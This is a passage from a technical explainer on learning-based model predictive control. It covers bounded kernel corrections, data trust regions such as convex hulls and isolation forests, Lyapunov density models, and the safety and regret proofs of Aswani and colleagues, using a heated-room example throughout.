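### An estimator that returns to the physical model

Aswani and colleagues wanted a correction that is smooth enough for an optimiser and can never exceed the error bound. They adapted the *Nadaraya-Watson estimator*, which predicts the error at a new point by averaging the errors observed nearby. If Y₁ to Y_n are the observed errors and w₁ to w_n their weights, the prediction is

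O(x, u) = (w₁Y₁ + … + w_nY_n) / (λ + w₁ + … + w_n)

Each weight depends on how far the measurement's state and input are from the new state and input. It is largest at distance zero and reaches zero at a distance h, the *bandwidth*. Aswani and colleagues added the small positive number λ and suggest a value of 0.001.

Suppose all the nearby measurements in the room show an error of 0.15. The prediction then depends only on their total weight:

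| Total weight of nearby data | Calculation | Predicted correction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.15 × 2 / 2.001 | about 0.15 |
| 0.001 | 0.15 × 0.001 / 0.002 | 0.075 |
| 0 | 0 / 0.001 | 0 |

The correction is zero when there is no data nearby, so the learned model makes the same prediction as the physical model. Without λ, the last row would be zero divided by zero.

The formula is a weighted average of the observed errors and zero, which has weight λ. If W is convex (it has no gaps or dents) and contains zero and every observed error, then it also contains every such average, so the correction stays within W. In the room, the correction can then never exceed 0.2 degrees in either direction, whatever the data. Sensor noise could push an observed error outside W, which is one more reason to include the noise in the bound.

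The correction can still be wrong, as in the cloudy-weather example. At worst it is −0.2 degrees when it should be 0.2, which makes the learned model wrong by 0.4 degrees, twice as much as the physical model.

The correction can also return to zero very suddenly. For the compressor, Aswani and colleagues used a common weighting function, the Epanechnikov kernel. With this kernel, a single measurement at 99 per cent of the bandwidth still has a weight of about 0.03 and gives a predicted correction of 0.145, but at the full bandwidth the correction is zero. The distance over which the controller relies on a measurement depends much more on the bandwidth than on λ. The kernel also has a corner at its edge, so it does not quite meet the smoothness condition in their theorem. A weighting function that flattens out towards the edge would meet it.

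A smaller bandwidth gives a more detailed correction but needs more data. Aswani and colleagues suggest shrinking the bandwidth h in proportion to n^(−1/d), where n is the number of measurements and d is the number of states and inputs together. For the room, where d is 2, halving the bandwidth then takes 4 times as much data. The compressor has four states and one input, so it would take 32 times as much. They reduced this to 8 by using only the air flow, the pressure and the input, because they knew from the equations that the other variables mattered little to the error.

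A Gaussian process fitted to residuals also usually predicts corrections near zero far from its data, because engineers normally set its default prediction to zero. An ordinary neural network has no such default, so its corrections far from the data can be large, and the controller then needs the explicit limits in the next section.

### Getting varied data from safe experiments

Any type of model needs data with *sufficient excitation*, meaning that the inputs and states vary enough to reveal all the behaviour to be learned. Linear systems have an exact test for this. For example, the heating inputs 1, 1, −1 contain the consecutive pairs (1, 1) and (1, −1). Neither pair is a multiple of the other, so the sequence is *persistently exciting* of order 2. Constant heating fails the test because it repeats the same pair. Schoellig and colleagues explain that, without noise, A and B can be determined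 from the data for a controllable linear system with n states if the input is persistently exciting of order n + 1. The room has one state, so it needs order 2, and three well-chosen inputs are enough.

The test does not depend on the size of the inputs, so 0.01, 0.01 and −0.01 also pass, although inputs that small are almost useless when there is a disturbance.

For a nonlinear correction, Aswani and colleagues require every point in the permitted set of states and inputs to lie within h/2 of a measurement. In the room, where x and u both range from −2 to 2, a square grid needs 144 measurements when h = 0.5. With five variables of the same range, the grid needs about 1.9 million. A good controller makes these measurements harder to collect, because it keeps the room near its target and rarely visits the rest of the grid. If the data become dense everywhere, the controller's decisions approach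 those of one that knows the true dynamics, as the section on optimisation explains.

The physical model can help engineers collect varied data safely. Suppose they want to learn the room's error at full power, and alternate full heating with full cooling, starting from the target. Without its bound, the physical model predicts that the temperature will settle into a safe swing of about half a degree either side of the target. But the sun adds 0.15 degrees at every step, so the peaks climb slowly from 1.15 degrees above the target, and the eighteenth burst of heating takes the room more than 2 degrees above it.

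Suppose the engineers now check each input against the bound before applying it. The next temperature will certainly stay within the limits if 0.9x + 0.5u lies between −1.8 and 1.8. The first twelve bursts of heating pass unchanged. From the thirteenth, the check reduces the heating slightly, to about 1.97 in the long run, and the room never goes above 1.95 degrees. The experiment loses almost none of its variation. It can't collect data on full heating in a room that is already warm, but the finished controller isn't allowed to use full heating there either while the same bound applies. If the engineers later shrink the bound, the controller may enter conditions that no experiment has covered.

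This example checks only one step ahead, which is enough for the room but not for a car. Aswani and colleagues point out that a physical model could in principle be used to design a whole trajectory that explores safely, but they leave how to do this as an open problem. Weak excitation reduces their controller's performance but does not make it less safe.

Several short experiments can replace a long one. Schoellig and colleagues describe a version of the excitation test that combines separate recordings, none of which would pass alone. This helps when a system drifts towards its limits, because engineers can stop each run early and restart from a safe state.

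Engineers can also choose experiments for the information they give. *Active learning* selects the measurement that should reduce uncertainty most, for example by steering the system towards states where the model is least certain. *Dual control* does this during normal operation by adding a reward for information to the controller's objective. A room's heating controller might occasionally heat a little more than comfort requires to learn the effect. Both methods tend to push the system towards unfamiliar conditions, so they need the safety check more than ordinary operation does.

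Simulation avoids the danger. Moore and colleagues ran 512 simulated robots at once, first with random movements and then with the controller they were training, so that the data covered the conditions the controller actually met. Their store of recent data held about five million steps, or 29 hours of motion, including many falls that would have damaged a real robot. A model trained this way also learns the simulator's errors. To make the model less dependent on any one error, they varied the robot's mass, the friction and the slope of the ground from run to run.

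## Keeping plans inside the region covered by data

Suppose the room's old controller always set u close to −x, so it cooled by about one unit when the room was one degree too warm. In the records, the deviation x and the input u both lie between −1 and 1, and u never differs from −x by more than 0.2, so the records fill a narrow diagonal strip on a graph of u against x. None are near (1, 1), which would mean heating a room that is already too warm. A learned model still makes a prediction there, and if that prediction is favourable, the optimiser will plan to go there.

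A data trust region is a constraint that rules out such plans. The simplest one keeps each variable within its recorded range. In the room, this gives a box with x and u both between −1 and 1, which includes the corner (1, 1). A tighter constraint keeps plans inside the *convex hull*, the smallest region without dents or gaps that contains every record. Here the hull is the strip itself, where |x + u| is at most 0.2. It covers only 19 per cent of the box and excludes (1, 1), where x + u is 2.

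The table gives the usual choices of condition. Let z be the state and input together, z₁ to z_N the records, and y₁ to y_N the outputs measured at those records. A controller that plans several steps ahead applies the chosen condition at every step.

| Region | Condition on z | Cost for the optimiser | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | Each variable lies between its smallest and largest recorded value | Two linear limits per variable | Admits combinations that nobody recorded |
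| Convex hull | z = w₁z₁ + … + w_Nz_N, with weights of at least 0 that add up to 1 | One extra variable per record, but everything stays linear | Fills in holes and bends, and outliers stretch it |
| One-class support vector machine | α₁exp(−γ‖z − z₁‖²) + … + α_N exp(−γ‖z − z_N‖²) ≥ ρ | Nonlinear, and slow in standard solvers | Too tight or too loose if γ is badly chosen |
| Isolation forest | z passes more than d questions in every tree | One yes-or-no variable for each end point of each tree | Cuts off thinly covered areas |
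| Extended hull | The hull condition for z and the predicted output together, using the records (z_i, y_i) | The hull's cost, plus the learned model inside the condition | Excludes predictions better than the best record |
| Ensemble or predictive variance | The variance of the prediction at z is at most τ | Several models to evaluate, or a Gaussian process | Models can agree on the same mistake |

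The hull adds one variable per record at each step of the plan, so 1,000 records and 15 steps give the optimiser 15,000 extra variables. Engineers can instead describe the hull by its flat faces. This takes only a few inequalities for the strip, but the number of faces grows quickly with the number of variables in each record.

### Where the convex hull fails

The hull works in the room because the strip is straight. In *Obey validity limits of data-driven models*, Schweidtmann, Weber and colleagues (2020) tested the hull on eight artificial two-variable data sets, some of which were curved, split into clusters or hollow in the middle. They trained a small neural network on each data set to reproduce a known function. An optimiser then searched for each network's lowest prediction, once within the hull and once within a region defined by a one-class support vector machine.

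The support vector machine puts a smooth bump on selected records and admits every point where the weighted sum of the bumps is high enough. A larger γ makes the bumps narrower, so the region fits the records more tightly. (The paper describes this effect the other way round, which does not match its own formula.) A second setting limits the share of records that may fall outside, and Schweidtmann and colleagues set it to 3 per cent. They report these prediction errors at the chosen points:

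| Data set | Error with hull | Error with support vector machine |
|---|---|---|
| Banana | 8.52 | 0.11 |
| Two circles | 3.65 | 0.01 |
| Box | 2.14 | 0.07 |
| Box with hole | 1.65 | 0.70 |
| Circle with hole | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| Two ovals | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Oval | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Second box | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The "banana" data follow a curve, and the hull also includes the empty space inside the bend. The optimiser chose a point on the hull's edge where there were no data. The network predicted −5.2 there, but the true value was about 3.3. The lowest prediction within the other region was −4.3, which was nearly correct. Someone who compared only the predictions would have preferred the hull's answer. The first box-shaped set has no bend or hole, but a few noisy outliers stretched its hull into areas with almost no data.

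Schweidtmann and colleagues suggest using a test from topology to choose between the two regions. A program draws a circle around every record and gradually enlarges the circles. If some groups of circles stay apart for a long time, the data have separate clusters, and if a gap takes a long time to fill, the data have a hole. The engineer uses the support vector machine if the test finds clusters or a hole, and the hull otherwise. However, the test found neither in the banana-shaped data, so the rule picks the hull for the data set where the hull did worst. The researchers acknowledge that the test cannot detect a bend. For a learned controller, it is therefore safer to reject the hull if the test finds clusters or a hole, but not to trust the hull just because the test finds neither.

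Searching the tighter region does not have to be slow. For the banana, the researchers' own solver took 417 seconds when it treated every intermediate quantity as a separate variable. It took 0.19 seconds when they substituted those quantities into one formula and searched over only the two original variables, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the hull. They also tried the method on records from a refinery's sulphur recovery unit, where the networks have 20 inputs, and the solver chose an air flow in 0.33 seconds. This test covered a single step, and they had no physical model of the plant to check the result, so it is evidence only of speed.

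### Isolation forests and the extended hull

An *isolation forest* consists of many trees that repeatedly split the records into two groups using random questions, such as whether x is below 0.3. An unusual record ends up alone after a few questions, while a record close to many others takes many more. Shi, Emadikhiav and colleagues (2022), in *Constraint Learning to Define Trust Regions in Predictive-Model Embedded Optimization*, turned this into a constraint by requiring a plan to go through more than d questions in every tree. They set d to about half the average number of questions that the training records go through.

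The isolation forest was compared with other regions on 210 problems, which combined seven functions of between 2 and 10 variables, ten data sets per function and three types of learned model. The baseline only required each variable to stay within its scaled range, so its region was in effect a box. On average, the isolation forest reduced the prediction error at the chosen point by 82 per cent relative to this baseline, compared with 75 per cent for the support vector machine, 63 per cent for a limit on the distance to the nearest record, and 50 per cent for the hull. The true results also improved, and with the isolation forest they were better than the baseline's in 194 problems and worse in 15.

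These tests favour trust regions because Shi and colleagues centred the data on the true minimum, so any rule that keeps the optimiser near the middle of the data also pushes it towards the right answer. An old controller's records are unlikely to be centred on the best way to run the system.

Solving times depended heavily on the software. On a function with four variables, most problems with the isolation forest took less than two seconds, while those with the support vector machine often took most of the 60 minutes allowed in a general-purpose solver. The specialised solver of Schweidtmann and colleagues avoids most of that delay. But even two seconds would be too slow for the four-legged robot described earlier, which must make each decision within 20 milliseconds.

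*An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (Zhu and Burer, 2025) keeps the hull but builds it from inputs and outputs together. In the paper's example, the true cost is (x − 1.75)², and the learned model is a straight line fitted to records at x = 1, 1.75, 2.25 and 3. Within the ordinary hull, from 1 to 3, the line is lowest at x = 1, where it predicts a cost of 0.09 but the true cost is 0.56. In the extended hull, the prediction must also be a weighted average of the recorded costs, with the same weights that produce x. At x = 1 the only such average is the recorded cost of 0.56, so the prediction of 0.09 is excluded. The optimiser therefore moves to about x = 1.37, where the line predicts 0.28 and the true cost is 0.14.

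The method reduces the prediction error from 0.47 to 0.14, but it doesn't guarantee a good decision. The choice is still worse than the record at 1.75, whose cost is zero.

Zhu and Burer ran 37,800 experiments on the same seven functions, and the extended hull had a smaller prediction error than the ordinary hull in more than 60 per cent of them. On one function with evenly spread data, the extended hull's median error was 9 per cent of the box's, compared with 99 per cent for the ordinary hull and 90 per cent for the isolation forest. On another, the isolation forest's median error was 47 per cent larger than the box's, although it had done well in the earlier comparison. The shape of the data probably explains much of this discrepancy. Shi and colleagues drew correlated variables, which leave the corners of a box empty, as in the room. Zhu and Burer's variables were independent, so a box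 fitted the data fairly well.

Data from a working controller are usually correlated because the controller chooses the input from the state, so a box is a poor choice unless the engineers deliberately varied the inputs. A hull constraint may reject ordinary operation in systems with very many variables. Zhu and Burer cite a finding that, with 100 or more variables, a new sample almost never falls inside the hull of the old ones.

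### Using disagreement between models

Engineers can also train several models and allow only points where their predictions agree. Suppose the room's records lie exactly on u = −x, and ignore the sun. One model learns 0.9x + 0.5u and another learns 0.7x + 0.3u. Both predict 0.4x on the line, so they fit the records equally well. At (1, 1) they predict 1.4 and 1.0, so a limit on the disagreement would exclude that point.

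But many training methods push coefficients toward small values, so all the models might learn 0.2x − 0.2u, which also equals 0.4x on the line. At (1, 1) the models would then agree on a prediction of 0, although the room would reach 1.4. A Gaussian process would flag this point as uncertain unless its length scale were too long.

### Hard limits and penalties

A hard limit excludes every plan that leaves the region. A penalty allows these plans but adds to the objective being minimised, usually in proportion to the distance outside the region. For the strip, the penalty at (1, 1) might be λ times the excess of |x + u| over 0.2, which is 1.8λ. If λ is 1 and the learned model wrongly predicts that this point lowers the objective by 3, the optimiser still chooses it, because 3 is more than 1.8. The model's predictions are least reliable outside the region, where the penalty has to outweigh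 them, so no fixed λ is certain to be large enough.

A hard limit on the state can leave the optimiser with no permitted plan. If somebody leaves a door open and the room reaches 1.5 degrees above its target, outside the recorded range, no input can bring it back at once. With a penalty instead, the optimiser can still find a plan, and the penalty favours plans that return the room to recorded temperatures. A designer can combine the two by keeping a hard limit on the inputs and penalising states outside the recorded range, or can plan with the physical model alone until the room is back in the region.

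There is little direct evidence on which form works better. Shi and colleagues tried both for a region based on the directions in which the data vary most, with very similar results. However, this was the weakest region in their comparison and reduced the prediction error by only 23 per cent, so the similarity may not extend to regions that restrict the optimiser more. Boney and colleagues' results, discussed earlier, suggest that a penalty can be good enough for performance, but the separate safety limits must remain hard.

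### A check that follows the planned trajectory

Sometimes the conditions the model must cover change during the optimisation. In the glider work of Affinita and colleagues, each new wing shape has a different best flight path, with different speeds and angles to the air. Requiring reliable predictions under all flying conditions would have ruled out good wings because of conditions they never meet. A fixed list of conditions could miss some that the wings do meet.

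Their program therefore repeats the check after every change to the wing. It computes the best flight paths for the current shape, then marks the points close to those paths on a grid of 1,024 combinations of angle and *Reynolds number*, which depends on speed and wing size. The aerodynamic network outputs a confidence between 0 and 1 for each shape and condition, and this must be at least 0.6 at every marked point. For a network without such an output, the researchers suggest ensemble disagreement, data density or the conformal bounds described earlier.

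The average gliding distance rose from 24 metres with the initial wings to 60, compared with 41 for the next best method. All the methods used the same confidence rule, so the difference between them came from the search. To test the rule, the researchers removed it when optimising a wing for short landings. The predicted value being minimised was then 17 per cent lower, but the confidence fell almost to zero and the wing's upper surface crossed its lower one. XFoil, a conventional aerodynamics program, failed to produce a result at 92 per cent of the points near the flight path. At the remaining points, the network's median error was 13 per cent, compared with 3.5 per cent when the rule was used.

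The network learned from XFoil's simulations, so the comparison shows how well it reproduces XFoil but cannot reveal errors the two share. Affinita and colleagues did not fly the gliders.

### Near the data now, but not later

A plan can satisfy every condition in the table now and still lead to a state where the data cover no input. Suppose the engineers recorded only short bursts of heating, with inputs between 0.5 and 1 and deviations between −1 and 1. The controller starts at the target, with no disturbance, and applies the weakest recorded input, 0.5, at every step. The deviation rises to 0.25, 0.48, 0.68 and 0.86, all within the data. The next step takes it to 1.02, outside the data, and any other recorded input would have taken it further.

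The diagonal strip does not have this problem. From any point in it, the old state contributes at most 0.4 to the next deviation, the width of the strip at most 0.1, and the error bound at most 0.2. The next deviation is therefore at most 0.7, and the controller can then choose u = −x again.

Kang, Gradu and colleagues (2022), in *Lyapunov Density Models*, build this reasoning into the constraint. Let P(x, u) be the density of the data and c the lowest density that the designer accepts. A *Lyapunov density model* is a continuous function G with two properties:

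1. G(x, u) is at least −log P(x, u).
2. After any state and input, there is a next input for which G is no larger than before.

The controller may use only inputs for which G is at most −log c. The first property ensures that the density is at least c at each step, and the second ensures that there is always another permitted input at the next step. The permitted region is an invariant set, as in the earlier sections, but the designer derives it from the data density instead of the physical limits.

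The least restrictive G is the negative natural logarithm of the lowest density that the system must pass through if the controller chooses all later inputs as well as possible. Suppose one input has a density of 0.2 but leads unavoidably to states where the density is 0.001, while another has a density of 0.05 and lets the controller stay at that density. With c = 0.01, an ordinary density limit allows both. The new constraint limits G to 4.6, the negative logarithm of c. G is 6.9 for the first input and 3.0 for the second, so the constraint excludes the first.

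To compute G, a program starts with −log P and repeats the update

G(x, u) ← max{−log P(x, u), min over u′ of G(x_next, u′)}

until the values settle. This is close to the way many reinforcement learning methods estimate future reward, so engineers can adapt existing software.

Planning further ahead with an ordinary density limit does not solve the problem. For any planning horizon, Kang and colleagues construct data that look attractive for exactly that many steps and then run out. The controller fails on these data even if it knows the dynamics and the density perfectly. Kang and colleagues also show that the controller used to collect the data matters. On a system that spirals outwards by itself, data collected with random inputs had only a tiny invariant region at high density, whereas most of the dense region was invariant when a noisy but stabilising controller had collected the data.

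Simulated tests of the Lyapunov density model covered a one-legged hopping robot, a lunar lander and the blood glucose of a diabetic patient. All the controllers planned with learned models. Limits on density or ensemble disagreement gave better results than no limit, and the Lyapunov density model gave the best results in all three tasks. Each score is the median of five training runs, using the threshold that worked best for that method. On a real machine, engineers would have to find that threshold without the falls and crashes that guided the choice in simulation.

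The guarantee holds for a correct G, but in practice G is another neural network trained on the same limited data. Its errors matter most for unfamiliar inputs, so the researchers add a training term that raises G's values for them. They also derive a weaker guarantee that allows for learning errors, but it deteriorates over time if training discounts later steps. With c = 0.1 and a discount of 0.99 per step, the guaranteed density after 100 steps is about 0.002, before subtracting anything for learning errors. The theory also assumes that the state and input determine the next state exactly, so it does not account for disturbances such as sunshine.

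Even a perfect G would only keep the system near its data. Kang and colleagues note that this does not guarantee accurate predictions, and it does not guarantee safety either. They could use falls as a sign that the robot had left the region covered by data, because their data came mostly from states without failures. Moore and colleagues' records of the four-legged robot contain many falls, so a density limit based on those records could allow plans that lead to falls. The physical model therefore has to check every plan separately.

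### Widening the region in stages

Confining a controller to old data may limit it to repeating old behaviour. Kang and colleagues saw this with the hopping robot, which fell over with a loose threshold, hopped to its goal with a moderate one, and stood still with a very strict one. With the extended hull, the predicted cost is a weighted average of recorded costs, so it can never be lower than the lowest of them, although the real cost may be.

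Most regions give the optimiser more freedom, because it can combine records or interpolate between them. In a second test, Shi and colleagues removed all the data around the true minimum. On one function whose minimum is −6.55, the best record averaged −1.91. With a neural network as the learned model and the isolation forest defining the region, the optimiser found points that averaged −3.76. With another type of learned model, the same region gave −1.92, hardly better than the best record, while the much looser region based on the main directions of variation gave −4.57. Restricting the search can therefore make the result much worse when the best solution lies in a gap in the data.

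Widening the region in stages recovers some of this loss. In the sunlit room, the old rule u = −x leaves the temperature 0.25 degrees above the target. The ideal input at x = 0 is −0.3, just outside the strip. Within the strip, the controller can add 0.2 units of cooling to the old rule, which brings the room to 0.08 degrees above the target. The engineers then try slightly stronger cooling, checking each input against the physical model before applying it. When they have enough new records, they refit the learned model and widen the strip to 0.3. The room then settles exactly on target.

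The new measurements are essential when widening the region in stages. Zhu and Burer enlarged their extended hull by 5 and then 10 per cent of the size of the permitted range without collecting more data, and the prediction error usually rose each time. They did not test enlarging it after new measurements, so their result is not evidence against widening in stages.

Extending the region in small steps also cannot reach every improvement. A robot that trots well might move faster if it galloped, but the movements in between may be worse than either gait. An optimiser that extends its region a little at a time is then unlikely to reach the gallop. Engineers who want the robot to gallop have to collect data on galloping separately, as Moore and colleagues did in simulation.

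## Optimising with the learned model while checking the physical model

A plan can stay close to the recorded data and still take the system past a limit, so the controller needs a separate safety check on every plan. Aswani and colleagues build this check into the optimisation and call the result *learning-based MPC*. The controller scores each candidate sequence of inputs using the learned model's predictions, but it can only use a sequence if the physical model's predictions meet the tightened limits and end in the invariant set.

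### The optimisation problem

Let x be the measured state and u_0, …, u_(N−1) the inputs of a plan with N steps. The learned model, with its correction O, predicts the states x̃_0 to x̃_N, and the physical model predicts x̄_0 to x̄_N. X and U are the permitted states and inputs, R_i is the set of errors that can accumulate in i steps, and Ω is the invariant set. X ⊖ R_i means all states that stay in X whatever error from R_i one adds to them. The controller minimises the cost

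ψ(θ, x̃_0, …, x̃_N, u_0, …, u_(N−1))

under these conditions:

| Condition | Steps | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| x̃_0 = x̄_0 = x | Start | Both models start from the measured state |
| x̃_(i+1) = Ax̃_i + Bu_i + O(x̃_i, u_i) | 0 to N−1 | The learned model predicts performance |
| x̄_(i+1) = Ax̄_i + Bu_i | 0 to N−1 | The physical model predicts the states to check |
| u_i = Kx̄_i + c_i | 0 to N−1 | Each input is feedback plus an adjustable part |
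| x̄_i ∈ X ⊖ R_i | 1 to N | Planned states leave room for accumulated error |
| u_i ∈ U ⊖ KR_i | 0 to N−1 | Planned inputs leave room for later feedback |
| (x̄_N, θ) ∈ Ω ⊖ (R_N × {0}) | End | The plan ends in the invariant set, with a margin |

The optimiser chooses the adjustable parts c_0 to c_(N−1) and θ, a number or list of numbers that selects a steady state for the end of the plan. According to the physical model, a constant heating input of 0.3 holds the room 1.5 degrees above its target. A plan may therefore end near that temperature with that input, or near the target with none. This lets the controller find plans from more starting states than if every plan had to end at the target.

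Aswani and colleagues' printed formula subtracts the margin for one step too few from the state limits, so an engineer who copies the problem from the paper should check that index. In the room, the formula would allow a planned temperature of exactly 2 degrees after one step, and an error of 0.2 would raise that to 2.2. Their proof uses the margins in the table above.

### Why there is always another safe plan

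Suppose the controller has found a plan that meets all the conditions, and it applies the plan's first input. Let w be the physical model's error at this step. The proof has to show that the new state is within the limits and that a safe plan exists from there.

1. The new state is x̄_1 + w. The plan kept x̄_1 inside X ⊖ R_1, and R_1 is simply W, so the new state is in X for any w in W.
2. To build a new plan, take the old one without its first step, keep the remaining adjustable parts and θ, and add one last input from the invariant set's own policy. The feedback gain reacts to the error, so the new physical prediction i steps ahead is x̄_(i+1) + (A + BK)^i w.
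3. The old plan left a margin of R_(i+1) at that moment. By definition, R_(i+1) is R_i plus (A + BK)^i W. The error uses up at most the second part, and the R_i that remains is exactly the margin required of a state i steps ahead. The same calculation, multiplied by K, covers the inputs.
4. Where the old plan ended, the new prediction is still in Ω with a margin of R_(N−1). The invariant set's policy keeps any state of Ω inside Ω despite an error in W. One more step therefore leads to a state in Ω with a margin of W + (A + BK)R_(N−1), which equals R_N.

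The new plan meets every condition, so the same argument applies at every later step, a property called *recursive feasibility*.

To see how the margins work in the room, suppose electricity is cheap, the room is 1 degree above its target, and the controller makes a three-step plan that stores as much heat as it can. All the planned states lie exactly on their limits. Now suppose the worst possible error, 0.2, occurs in the first step.

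| Time step | Old plan | Old limit | New plan | New limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2.0 (measured) | 2 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 4 | | | 0.85 | 1.65 |

The old plan had an input of 0.16 for the second step. Feedback lowers it by 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, to zero, and the room's natural cooling brings the prediction to 1.8. The last row comes from the added input, u = −0.8 × 1.7.

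### The proof does not use the learned model's accuracy

O appears only in the condition that calculates the learned states, and those states have no limits. So the learned model can change which safe plan the controller chooses, but it can't make an unsafe plan acceptable or rule out the safe plan constructed in the proof. The designer can also choose any cost, and it can change from one step to the next.

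Dogan, Shen and Aswani (2021), in *Regret Analysis of Learning-Based MPC with Partially-Unknown Cost Function*, point out that successive versions of the learned model need not resemble each other either. They prove this for a simpler controller, which requires the physical prediction to be in Ω ⊖ W after the first step instead of at the end. The proof is only a few lines long because the next state is certain to be in Ω, where the invariant set's policy supplies all later inputs. However, this controller works only from states that can reach Ω in one step, while the full version allows N steps. This restriction matters for a car with a small invariant set, but not for the room, where Ω is the entire permitted range.

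Safety doesn't depend on finding the best plan. A neural network in the cost function usually makes the problem non-convex, so an optimiser may stop at a poor solution or run out of time. But the conditions on the physical model are linear, so solving a much simpler optimisation problem gives a safe plan, and the plan from the proof requires no search. This is an advantage over the reactor controller described earlier, whose plans could break the limits if the operator stopped the optimiser early.

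The proof requires that W contains every error, that the invariant set is not empty, and that a safe plan exists at the start. It also assumes that the controller measures every state variable. *Statistical Results on Filtering and Epi-convergence for Learning-Based Model Predictive Control* (Aswani, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2012) shows why this last assumption is hard to avoid. Suppose the air in a room gains 0.1 degrees per step for every degree by which the wall is warmer than expected, and the only thermometer measures the air. A wall that stays two degrees warmer than expected gives the same readings as sunshine that adds 0.2 degrees per step, so no calculation can recover both the wall temperature and the unknown error. Some systems with special structure are exceptions.

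The same note proposes reducing sensor noise by taking several readings between changes of input and fitting a smooth curve to them. The controller limits the estimate to values that the noise bound allows. The estimate is usually more accurate than a single reading, but its worst-case error is larger. If a thermometer can be wrong by 0.05 degrees, the estimate can be wrong by 0.1 degrees, and the safety margin has to cover that.

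### The heated room with a good and a bad learned model

With a one-step plan, the room's controller only has to keep u between −2 and 2, and 0.9x + 0.5u between −1.8 and 1.8. Let the cost be the square of the learned model's prediction for the next deviation.

The old rule u = −0.8x leaves the sunlit room 0.3 degrees above its target, because 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.15 = 0.3. A correct learned model includes the 0.15 degrees that sunshine adds at each step. From x = 0.3, the controller chooses u = −0.84, and the room reaches its target in one step. The controller then applies u = −0.3 to keep it there. The physical model predicts −0.15 at each of these steps, far from the limit, so the check doesn't change the controller's actions.

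Now suppose a software fault sets the learned model's correction to −3. The model then predicts that the room will lose three degrees at every step, so the controller heats as much as it can. The table compares this controller with one that has the same learned model and input limit but no physical check.

| Step | Input with check | Room with check | Input without check | Room without check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
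| 1 | 2 | 1.15 | 2 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 1.53 | 1.95 | 2 | 2.19 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 1.95 | 2 | 3.12 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 1.95 | 0.39 | 3.15 |

With the check, the room stays at 1.95 degrees above the target, within the limit of 2. Without it, the room exceeds the limit at the second step and settles at 3.15 degrees above the target.

Checking the limit on the learned model would not have helped. Without the physical check, its predictions for the first three steps are −2, −0.97 and −0.03 degrees, all within the limits, but the third step actually takes the room above 3 degrees. The strongest reason for keeping two models is that if the same faulty model chose and checked the inputs, the check would repeat the fault.

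### Reaching the target needs a further condition

The corrupted controller was safe but useless, because it held the room almost two degrees too warm. Aswani and colleagues call their first result stability, by which they mean only that the state stays within its limits. A second theorem bounds the state's distance from its target by the sum of a small constant ε and a term that dies away with time.

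The theorem requires that MPC with the physical model alone would reach the target if there were no disturbances. Engineers show this with a *Lyapunov function*, a quantity similar to energy that falls at every step until the system reaches the target. The cost function must be continuous, strictly convex and the same at every step. The correction must also be continuous, and the correction and the real error must both be smaller than some δ that depends on ε.

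The correction has to be small because it changes the chosen input. Compared with MPC on the physical model alone, learning-based MPC adds a disturbance equal to B times the difference between the inputs the two methods choose. If the correction is small, this difference is small too, so a controller that tolerates small disturbances will tolerate this one. The theorem proves that a suitable δ exists but gives no value for it, so engineers can't use the theorem to decide whether a particular neural network is acceptable.

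In the room, the one-step controller settles at the true error minus the learned correction. The earlier estimator, which keeps its correction within W, could at worst give −0.2, and the room would then settle at 0.35 degrees. This is slightly worse than the old rule but much better than 1.95. Bounding the correction is therefore worthwhile even though the safety proof doesn't require it.

For the common quadratic cost, Aswani and colleagues give a simple way to meet the Lyapunov condition. The cost adds up the squared distances of the states and inputs from the chosen steady state, with weights Q and R, and adds a final distance with weight P. A further term, with weight T, penalises a steady state away from the real target. P must solve

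(A + BK)ᵀP(A + BK) − P = −(Q + KᵀRK)

In the room, with Q = R = 1, this is 0.25P − P = −1.64, so P is about 2.19. Px² is the total cost of following u = −0.8x for ever from the deviation x with no disturbance, so the last term accounts for all the cost after the plan ends.

Even with a good learned model, the room can miss its target if the cost penalises the necessary input. Suppose the one-step cost is the squared next deviation plus u². With a perfect correction of 0.15, the controller chooses u = −0.36x − 0.06, and the room settles 0.43 degrees above the target, further away than under the old rule. Holding the target takes constant cooling, and the controller lowers its one-step cost by cooling less and accepting some deviation. Engineers who see such an offset should check the cost weights before concluding that the model is wrong.

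### With enough data, the controller approaches one that knows the dynamics

A third group of theorems shows that, with sufficient excitation, the inputs of learning-based MPC converge in probability to those of an MPC that predicts performance with the true dynamics. If the correction is a formula with adjustable coefficients, convergence also requires that some values of those coefficients make it match the true error. If the correction is a flexible estimator, the measurements must become dense over all permitted states and inputs.

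The optimiser can still choose badly even if the predicted cost eventually becomes correct at every fixed input. Suppose the true cost is u², with its minimum at zero, and the learned cost after n measurements is the same except for a false dip of depth 5 at u = 1 + 1/n. The dip narrows as n grows, so that it never includes u = 1. At any fixed input, the learned cost is eventually exact, because the dip has moved past. But the learned cost is always lowest inside the dip, so the optimiser exploits the model's error and its choice approaches 1 instead of 0. Aswani and colleagues rule this out by requiring the largest error over all states and inputs to shrink to zero. They also prove that their estimator achieves this if the data become dense, its smoothing settings shrink at the right rate and the true error has no jumps.

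Even in the limit, the controller obeys the physical model's margins. In the heat-storage example at the start, the safety check allowed an input of 0.36, while someone who knew the true error could have used 0.46. No amount of data for the learned model can remove that difference as long as W stays the same.

The theorems do not specify how to obtain the excitation. Dogan and colleagues use random experiments that pass the safety check. At time step t, their controller explores with probability min(1, c/t), where c is a constant. When it explores, it picks a random input from those that keep the physical prediction in Ω ⊖ W. In a room one degree above its target, this can be anything from full cooling to a heating input of 1.8. At all other steps, the controller optimises with its current estimate of the unknown parameters, and experiments become rarer as this estimate improves.

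They measure *regret*, the total reward lost by having to learn the parameters, compared with a controller that knows them from the start. They require both controllers to plan the same number of steps ahead, since otherwise the regret would also reflect the difference in planning horizon. Over T steps, their bound on the regret grows roughly in proportion to √T (log T)³, so the average regret per step approaches zero.

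The bound is weak for a real building. If all its constants were 1, √T (log T)³ would exceed T until about 24 million steps, or more than 450 years at one decision every ten minutes. Until then, a controller that lost one unit of reward at every step would also satisfy the bound. The analysis also assumes that the true error follows a known formula and that there is no random disturbance. Dogan and colleagues saw low regret in simulations of a heating and ventilation system, which is better evidence for their method than the bound.

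### The compressor simulation

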